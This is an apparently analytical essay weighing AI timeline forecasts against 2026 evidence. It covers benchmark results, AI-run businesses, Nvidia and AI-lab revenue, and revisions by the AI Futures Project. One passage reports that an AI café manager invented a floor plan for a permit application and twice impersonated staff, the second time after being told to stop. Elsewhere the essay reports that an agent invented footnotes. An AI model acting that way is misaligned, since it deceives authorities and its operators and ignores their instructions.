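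GDP.pdf, a related test made by Surge AI, shows roughly how such scores can arise. It consists of questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%. There are about 13 criteria per document, so a model would get about that score if it met each one independently 92% of the time. Models may therefore do nearly every part of a task well and still seldom get the whole task right.

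The AI Village gives agents real projects instead of simulated ones, to work on alone or in teams. By July, according to Wiblin, the agents had raised $2,000 for charity, held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended, and sold $200 worth of merchandise. Earlier models lost track of their tasks and needed people to step in. Newer ones keep going but spend too long planning. The projects, models and technical setup have all changed over time, so these results can't be used to measure a trend.

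Andon Labs has gone furthest, by putting AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In the café, an AI manager called Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the floor plan for that application, and twice impersonated Andon Labs employees while seeking an alcohol licence, the second time after being told to stop. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

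The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its AI manager, Luna, was fairly good at daily operations but did almost no strategic planning, where feedback is slowest. The loss is limited evidence that Luna managed badly, since most new cafés fail under human managers too. Without a person running a similar business on the same budget, nobody can tell how much of the loss Luna caused. The invented floor plan and the impersonation are stronger evidence, because an employer would probably dismiss a person for them.

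### One researcher's job

In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to get agents to do three tasks from Epoch's own work, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and then estimated when AI would succeed at them.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Date by which success was as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page for *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model | It worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
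| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that starting again was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text arrived on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The researcher found the article easier to produce than the web page, yet expected AI to become able to do it about a year later. Publishing the article took about two hours and was tedious, but it required no expertise. The hard part for AI was operating ordinary software through a screen. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons for such work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but were also doubling roughly twice a year. At that rate, computer use would trail coding by about three years. If coding time horizons now double every 3.6 months and those for computer use have not sped up, the ratio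 between them grows about 2.5-fold each year.

The trial covered three tasks from one job, judged by one person, so it cannot support a general forecast, and it predates several generations of models. Its advantage over benchmarks is that the researcher judged the results as someone who needed to use them. The researcher did not expect to be out of work in 2029, even if all three forecasts came true, because the job would shift towards whatever AI still did badly. If AI could prepare better questions for a podcast, for example, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People who define a job by the tasks they can list are therefore likely to expect its automation too early.

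### Vision and physical work

Some of these failures seem to involve vision. In Epoch AI's publishing task, Claude clicked on a menu and reported that no window had opened, although the researcher could see it. Models also hand in documents without checking how they look. Artificial Analysis reports that on AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 inspected images of its work about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in ten tasks. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its layouts as images, the share of agents that inspected their work rose from 15% to 97%, but the rate of serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%. Besiroglu had named human-like understanding of images as one of the abilities AI might still lack in 2025.

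Full automation of labour also needs robots, and the tests above involve none. The MIT study's best results, at 69%, were in installation, maintenance and repair, but they cover only the written part of those jobs, and the café's AI manager needed two people to make the coffee. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that had not been part of its training, though it still made mistakes. Later that year 1X began taking orders for a household robot that a human operator could guide remotely through unfamiliar chores. Chores done this way still need human labour. Robots have no training data comparable to the text of the internet, and practice with real objects is slow. Progress on office tasks therefore helps little in predicting when plumbing or surgery will be automated, which Erdil, following Moravec's paradox, expected to happen late.

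### Is the gap closing?

Forecasters with long timelines predicted roughly this pattern. Erdil had expected software engineering to be among the first jobs automated, and Besiroglu doubted that AI could act independently or stay coherent for long. By mid-2026 AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic but could not reliably keep a café supplied with food. On this view, rapid progress on work that developers can score is weak evidence of when other work will be automated.

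Forecasters with short timelines can point out that scores have risen on every kind of work that has been measured more than once. Earnings on Vending-Bench 2 rose tenfold in a year, and success on freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year. Few developers can have trained their models specifically to run vending machines, so some general ability must have carried over. Wiblin says models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" on messy work. If this progress continues, AI's performance on other work will eventually catch up with its performance on coding.

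The evidence shows that coding progress has some effect on other work, but not whether messy work is catching up, staying equally far behind or falling further behind. That depends partly on how improvement is measured. Wiblin reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's harder, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to 75% in nine months. The Remote Labor Index covers a similar period.

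| Measure of progress | Anthropic's programming tasks (10% to 75%) | Freelance projects (2.5% to 15.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 65 | 13 |
| Increase in success rate | 7.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Fall in failure rate | 72% | 14% |

AI performance on freelance work improved nearly as much as on programming when measured by the increase in success rate, but hardly at all when measured by the fall in failures. No measure is correct for every purpose, and a test's difficulty also affects how fast its scores can rise. Changes in graders, rating scales and agent software make comparisons over time even harder.

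A better measurement would use clean and messy versions of the same jobs. The clean version would supply the relevant facts and a precise request, while the messy one would leave the model to find the facts, ask questions and work out what the client wanted. Experienced workers would attempt both versions on the same terms, and human graders would judge all the results. Researchers would run old and new models with the same tools and budget, then record how many months passed between the first model to reach, say, 50% success on the clean version and the first to do so on the messy version. The GDPval experiment with missing context is a start, and repeating it for each new model would show whether the loss of performance is shrinking.

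To test AI on work with slow feedback, researchers would need something like Andon Labs' businesses, with several run by AI and several by people for at least a year. If messy work trailed clean work by a steady two or three years, 2045 would look much too late for remote work, provided that clean work kept improving. For the long-timeline forecasts to hold, the lag would have to grow by eight or nine months every year, so that a three-year lag today became about 15 years by the mid-2040s.

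## Did AI revenue slow as the 2045 forecast assumed?

Erdil expected each doubling of AI revenue to take longer than the last, and his date of about 2045 depends on that slowdown. He used Nvidia's sales to measure AI revenue, and their growth has since sped up. Among the companies that sell AI, Anthropic's revenue has risen sharply, but OpenAI's stopped growing this autumn.

### Nvidia's accounts

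The revenue figures below come from Nvidia's table of past quarters and, for the latest one, Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Of which data centres | Growth on previous quarter | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $39.1 billion | 12% | 69% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $41.1 billion | 6% | 56% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion | 22% | 62% |
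| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | 20% | 73% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | 20% | 85% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | 18% | 106% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 20% | 103% |

Revenue growth was still slowing when Erdil published his essay, and it slowed for one more quarter before picking up. He had noticed that Nvidia was adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. In the latest quarter, it added $78 billion.

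It helps to compare the result with three paths that Nvidia could have followed from April 2025.

| Path from the quarter ending April 2025 | Revenue in the quarter ending October 2026 | Growth in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth, as Erdil had observed | $74 billion | 7% |
| First doubling takes a year, then growth falls by 30% | $112 billion | 13% |
| Revenue doubles every year | $125 billion | 19% |
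| What happened | $115.8 billion | 20% |

Revenue clearly did not grow linearly. The steady and slowing paths are harder to tell apart because they diverge little over 18 months. Actual revenue is closer to the slowing path, because the weak quarter in mid-2025 cancelled out much of the later acceleration. The evidence against a slowdown is the growth rate, which has stayed near 20% for five quarters, when the slowing path would have brought it down to 13%.

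Growth may look weaker in the next quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 12% more than the quarter before, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the next quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. But companies have reasons to forecast cautiously, and Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same results, so it seems to be preparing for much more growth.

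### The extrapolation from October 2026

At the latest quarter's pace, Nvidia takes in $463 billion a year. Erdil's threshold, his estimate of the world's wage bill for remote work, was $20 trillion:

log₂(20,000 / 463) ≈ 5.4 doublings

Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in spring 2032. The same calculation from the quarter ending April 2025 gives early 2032, so the projected date without a slowdown has hardly changed.

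If growth instead falls by 30% per doubling and the first doubling takes *T* years, the *k*-th takes *T* / 0.7^(*k* − 1) years.

When *T* is one year, the first five doublings take 1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.2 years, or about 11.5 years together. A sixth would take 5.9 years, and Nvidia needs a little over 0.4 of it, which adds 2.6 years. The total is 14.1 years, so revenue reaches the threshold at the end of 2040. Starting from April 2025, the same assumptions would have given late 2049, so 18 months of data have moved the estimate nine years earlier.

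All of that shift comes from restarting the slowdown in October 2026. A slowing curve drawn in April 2025 would have had doublings taking 1.4 years by now, but they still take one year. If the slowdown is only late, and the next doubling takes 1.4 years, the threshold moves back to the end of 2046.

| Time for the next doubling (*T*) | Threshold reached with no further slowdown | Threshold reached if growth then falls by 30% per doubling |
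|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Mid-2029 | Late 2033 |
| 9 months | Late 2030 | Mid-2037 |
| 1 year | Spring 2032 | End of 2040 |
| 15 months | Mid-2033 | Mid-2044 |
| 18 months | End of 2034 | Start of 2048 |

Each month added to *T* delays the date in the last column by 14 months. For that date to be 2045, the next doubling would have to take about 16 months, which means growth of 14% a quarter instead of the recent 20%. That would be an ordinary slowdown for a company of Nvidia's size. Erdil's method can still produce 2045, but only if growth starts to slow almost immediately.

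### What the AI companies earn

Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending on chips. Whether they can keep spending depends largely on what they earn from AI. The two best-known sellers of AI have published or leaked much more about that in 2026 than before.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Its filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing added third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion, about 12.3 times as much as a year earlier (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*). OpenAI, which is still private, told investors that its revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10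 Billion in Third Quarter*).

More recent figures are annualised, and companies calculate those differently. OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

| Date | Anthropic, annualised | OpenAI, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $47 billion | |
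| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2026 (quarterly revenue × 4) | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | About $50 billion |

The May figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the July one from The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). The $81 billion comes from another Anthropic filing, in which the company also warned that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). That figure followed a surge within a single month, so it may not represent a lasting pace.

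OpenAI's figure is less certain. The News International put it near $70 billion in late September. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. The lower figure fits better with the $10 billion OpenAI earned in one quarter.

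Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue doubled every three to four months over the year to the third quarter, but about every six or seven months between May and the November filing, which is still faster growth than Nvidia's. OpenAI's growth has fallen from nearly 50% in a quarter to roughly zero over two months, partly because customers disliked its latest model. A bad product launch is weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole, especially when a rival is growing quickly. OpenAI's revenue has reached only half of the $100 billion a year that Besiroglu said would not change his view much.

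### Chips bought ahead of demand

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $131 billion a year in November, less than a third of Nvidia's. The gap means that investors and profits from older businesses are paying for many of the chips. Landymore reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, which is more than its revenue. The gap doesn't measure waste, though, because other companies also earn money from AI and the largest cloud companies use chips in their own products.

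Anthropic's filing shows how a slowdown could spread to chip sales. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that customers who pay by usage provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic's own contracts for computing power run for years, and some require it to pay for capacity it does not use. One equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has $895.4 billion of computing commitments in total. That is 11 times its annualised revenue in November.

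Such contracts could keep chip sales high for a while after AI revenue stopped growing, so Nvidia's accounts would show the slowdown late. New orders could then fall abruptly. Some of Nvidia's newer customers may also be less able to withstand a slowdown. Sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in the year to October, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%.

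Internet revenue has doubled only twice since 2000. If Nvidia's revenue also doubled only twice more, it would level off at about $1.9 trillion, less than a tenth of the threshold. The internet's growth had not yet slowed in its fourth or fifth year, and the AI boom that began with ChatGPT is now four years old, so it may be too early to see a slowdown.

A forecaster who distrusts chip sales could start from the $131 billion instead. Revenue would then have to double 7.3 times to reach $20 trillion. With a 30% slowdown, it would get there around 2056 if the first doubling takes a year, or in 2041 if it takes six months, which is closer to Anthropic's recent pace. Which company's revenue the forecaster follows therefore matters as much as the slowdown does.

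### Revenue per chip

Erdil also expected that revenue per chip, then about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent, would not rise dramatically until AI had automated much of the economy.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then $47 billion, and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $27 billion a year. Together, that is about $74 billion a year, or $3,700 per H100 equivalent. This understates the average because it omits every other company's AI revenue. The whole industry would have had to earn $200 billion a year for the average to be $10,000.

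It would be fairer to Anthropic and OpenAI to count only the chips they use. Leading laboratories use less than half of the total, according to the title of Epoch AI's article. The two companies earned $7,400 per chip if they had half of the total, or $14,800 if they had a quarter. Erdil's figure is in the middle of that range. Total revenue has multiplied since he wrote, but so has the number of chips, and these rough figures don't show a severalfold rise in revenue per chip across the industry.

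Anthropic appears to have earned far more from each chip in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, unless its chips became much cheaper. Franzen reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue for each dollar of that spending rose from 50 cents to $1.82. The improvement may be partly temporary, because cloud providers have at times refused to supply as much computing power as Anthropic wanted, and a company short of chips will use the ones it has more intensively. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

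H100 rents also rose, by 50% according to Wiblin, which left them nearly twice as high in July as they would have been if their usual decline had continued. People who rent chips presumably expect to earn more from them than before. They may be wrong, and a shortage alone can raise rents. Still, rising rents are some evidence against Erdil's suggestion that revenue per chip might fall by 2030. They also fit his expectation that computing power, more than demand, would limit what agents could do.

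### Spending on AI is not automated work

AI revenue could reach $20 trillion without AI doing all remote work. Customers also pay for work that nobody would have hired a person to do, such as the extra code that METR's staff now generate, and for tools that make employees more productive without replacing them. AI still fails most freelance projects, so more spending on it doesn't show that any whole occupation is close to disappearing.

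The threshold may also be too high. On METR's software tasks, agents cost about 3% of what a person would. If AI did all remote work at that price, customers would pay $600 billion a year, not $20 trillion, and Nvidia's revenue could pass that level in the first half of 2027. That would not mean AI was about to replace all remote workers, because the same revenue can correspond to very different amounts of work, depending on the price. Competition could widen the gap between revenue and the amount of work AI does. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that several companies with similar models could drive prices down even as the models became far more capable.

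Revenue reflects usage, prices and investors' confidence together, so it is more useful for measuring how fast the industry is growing than for predicting when remote work will be fully automated.

### A worked update of the 30%

Erdil's 30% chance of full remote-work automation within ten years roughly corresponds to revenue growth that does not slow. Suppose for simplicity that those are the same event. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability. If the revenue since April 2025 was *r* times as likely in a world without a slowdown as in a world with one,

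new probability = 0.3*r* / (0.3*r* + 0.7)

| How much likelier the evidence is without a slowdown (*r*) | Chance of full automation within ten years |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% |
| Twice as likely | 46% |
| Four times as likely | 63% |

This is an illustration, not Erdil's view. It uses one kind of evidence and leaves out everything else people have learned since.

The result depends on *r*, which nobody can measure. If Nvidia's growth was certain to stay this fast with no slowdown coming, an *r* of two means it had a 50% chance of staying this fast for 18 months even with a slowdown coming, and an *r* of four means it had a 25% chance. The internet's long run of doublings is evidence for a value near two, and so is Nvidia's revenue being so close to what it would have been on the slowing path. OpenAI's plateau also lowers the estimate slightly. On revenue alone, an update to between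 40% and 50% seems reasonable, which would make automation by 2035 about as likely as not without making 2045 an odd median.

### How revenue can also give much earlier dates

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used revenue to date the Automated Coder. They chose the revenue of the leading AI developer instead of Nvidia's, and tied it to ability instead of to the calendar. So far, that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *R* is the company's revenue today and *C* its best model's score, then when the score reaches *C*′,

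revenue = *R* × 10^((*C*′ − *C*)/15)

They then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and used their model of AI progress to estimate when AI would reach the corresponding level of ability. A shortage of data centres would delay that date, and AI that sped up research would bring it forward, a feedback that Erdil's curve does not include.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Lifland and colleagues expected that growth to slow soon and assumed a current rate of five to seven times a year. As an illustration, revenue of $81 billion would reach $1 trillion, a figure they did not use, in 1.4 years if it grew sixfold a year, but in 3.6 years if it doubled every year. The revenue method and two others contributed to medians for an Automated Coder between late 2027 and early 2030. These dates are much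 earlier than Erdil's partly because Lifland and colleagues assumed faster growth and partly because an AI that replaces programmers need not earn nearly as much as the world pays for remote work.

The AI Futures Project lists several weaknesses in forecasting from revenue. Besides its AI's ability, a company's revenue depends on its profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers. Even if those two stayed constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with ability. The forecasters gave more weight to extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers.

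Since their August post, growth has fallen short of their assumption. Anthropic's revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion in the November filing, a pace that would multiply it by three to four in a year. Tracking only Anthropic, the leader, may also exaggerate growth, because a customer who switches from OpenAI adds to Anthropic's revenue without spending any more on AI. The two companies' combined revenue would be a more reliable measure, but OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, and until then its revenue figures will depend on leaks.

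## How did forecasters with short timelines revise?

Most forecasters who expected AI to take over research or most mental work within a few years moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. By November 2026, some were close to their original dates again.

The AI Futures Project has the fullest record, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians going back to 2018. Greenblatt explained his revisions in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and in his Redwood Research essay of spring 2026. In the table, TED-AI stands for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and SAR for Superhuman AI Researcher.

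| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2027 | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| Jul 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to his model, and evidence that AI slowed developers down |
| Aug 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research before 2029 | 25% | 15% | Progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than usual |
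| Aug 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt |
| Nov 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | End of 2029 | Dec 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and the new model |
| Mar 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research before 2029 | 15% | Just under 30% | Better coding agents than he expected |
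| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Apr 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | The same |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Nov 2027 | New ways of estimating the date |
| Aug 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Jan 2030 | The same |
| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | Even odds before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

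### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and his colleagues began writing *AI 2027* in early 2024. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the story set in 2027 because they all still thought that year was one of the likeliest. Lifland said in episode 50 of the interview podcast AXRP (2026) that moving the story by a year or two would also have taken a lot of work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

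A forecaster's most likely year can come well before their median if they also allow for very late dates. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His probability was spread over many more years after the median than before it.

That winter, the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post exaggerated the delay by comparing the scenario's most likely year with dates from the project's new model. Some also mistook the default dates on the model's website, which were based on Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the forecasters as "backpedaling" from a prediction that AI would probably code autonomously by 2027. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that he had lost some trust in the forecasters because of a jump from 2027 to 2031.

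The change is smaller when we compare medians for the same milestone. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later. Both have since moved earlier, so an article that gives 2030 or later as Kokotajlo's median is outdated.

### Why the December model gave later dates

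The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches the horizon that a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The trend can slow if companies add chips and staff more slowly, or accelerate if AI speeds up research or each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last.

The model's next stage after coding is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and AI's taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. After that, progress keeps accelerating without more chips only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

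Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so each forecaster supplies a range for each one. The program runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and the forecaster then adjusts the resulting dates by judgement.

Some of the inputs are little more than guesses. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, while Lifland's figure was about 125 years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, or two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling that they then assumed. That is about equal to the gap between their medians for an Automated Coder, although the doublings would take less time in the model because they accelerate.

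With median settings, the project's earlier model had given 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The new model gave 2032. Most of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. The forecasters said that improvements like this to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

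Kokotajlo felt that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. Events since then have favored his intuition. Eleven months later, the project was most surprised by a large speed-up of research at Anthropic before full automation of coding, an effect that the new model had reduced.

### Comparing the scenario with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared the pace of each measurable change with the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. They found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the events the scenario described were on schedule.

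Progress relative to the scenario's predictions varied widely by measure. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the forecasters' published curve, which contained an error.

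The average also depended on the weighting. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging, but got 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead. They graded their own predictions, but published each one and its outcome in a spreadsheet.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August 2026, newer data had raised the estimate of the overall pace to 70–90% of the scenario's.

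In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was still far behind schedule. In November, they put it five months ahead. Either the contribution grew extremely quickly in between or their earlier estimates were too low. The earlier estimates relied mainly on surveys and judgements of individual productivity, while the November one was based on the pace of progress across a whole company.

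### The earlier dates of April and August

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project said it had moved its forecasts earlier mainly because of agentic coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needed from three years to one.

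A simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered.

| Kokotajlo's assumptions | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year horizon, 5.5 months per doubling | 12.3 | 68 months |
| Three-year horizon, 4 months per doubling | 12.3 | 49 months |
| One-year horizon, 4 months per doubling | 10.7 | 43 months |

The full model gives earlier dates than this, but most of the change comes from METR's measured doubling time. The rest comes from Kokotajlo's judgement about what an Automated Coder requires. The doubling time shortened partly because METR revised its set of tasks, so not all of the measured change reflects new progress.

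In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of dating the Automated Coder. One used revenue. The other, their favorite, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and *D* is the doubling time of *U* − 1, then

time remaining = *D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. With the five-month doubling time but an uplift today of only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, it would be spring 2030.

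Kokotajlo noted that all three methods gave him similar dates. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, but the forecasters admitted that their existing views might have unconsciously biased them. Lifland and colleagues settled on the following dates in August.

| Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
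| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span little more than two years, but the late ends of the forecasts differ by decades. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that even programmers at AI companies would be needed after 2070, in which case remote work would not be fully automated by 2045.

From August, the forecasters also based their dates on the assumption that development would go as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown. Some had already been assuming this, but for anyone who had not, the change would make the date earlier without any new evidence about AI.

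### The November forecast

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues abandoned most of that caution. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Lifland had moved the most, since in August his median for Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

They combined several simple extrapolations with a modified version of their model.

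| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
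| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The forecasters had derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from METR's estimate for Anthropic. In the last method, they kept only the simulations that showed this speed-up in November 2026 and looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in them. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because an increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the increase in most of the simulations they had kept.

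Even Kokotajlo's simulations, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters were therefore relying on runs that were very unlikely under their own model. If the model was wrong about how AI research works, and not just about its input values, those runs could match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

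### How much rests on METR's estimate?

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new dates. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on its capability index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. Combined with METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the extra speed, that ratio of about 1.9 reproduces the forecasters' figure:

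1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Other values within METR's uncertainty give very different results.

| Overall pace compared with before | Speed-up due to AI if it caused 80% of the change | If it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.1× | 1.05× |
| 1.4× (models from all developers) | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 1.7× | 1.45× |
| 2.8× (top of the confidence interval) | 2.4× | 1.9× |

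Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives a reason to prefer the last column. METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips, so Tadepalli thinks experiments and AI labor contributed about equally. Under a formula from Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast.

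Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, assuming that AI made researchers seven times as fast. He later worked out that, if this were true, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which he found hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The figure comes from another company, and it probably understates AI's total contribution because it leaves out any benefit researchers already got from GPT-5.2.

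The forecasters' own model also gave a reason for doubt, since a surprising measurement is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 was 4% beforehand, and that METR's result was *r* times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is real is

0.04*r* / (0.04*r* + 0.96)

That is 29% if *r* is 10 and reaches 50% only if *r* is 24. METR saw internal data, but its main estimate varied widely with the method of analysis, so 24 seems generous. Anyone who accepts the 1.7 must therefore also think the model's 4% was far too low. That is reasonable, because many of the model's inputs were guesses, but it means that November's revision was a change of model as well as a response to evidence.

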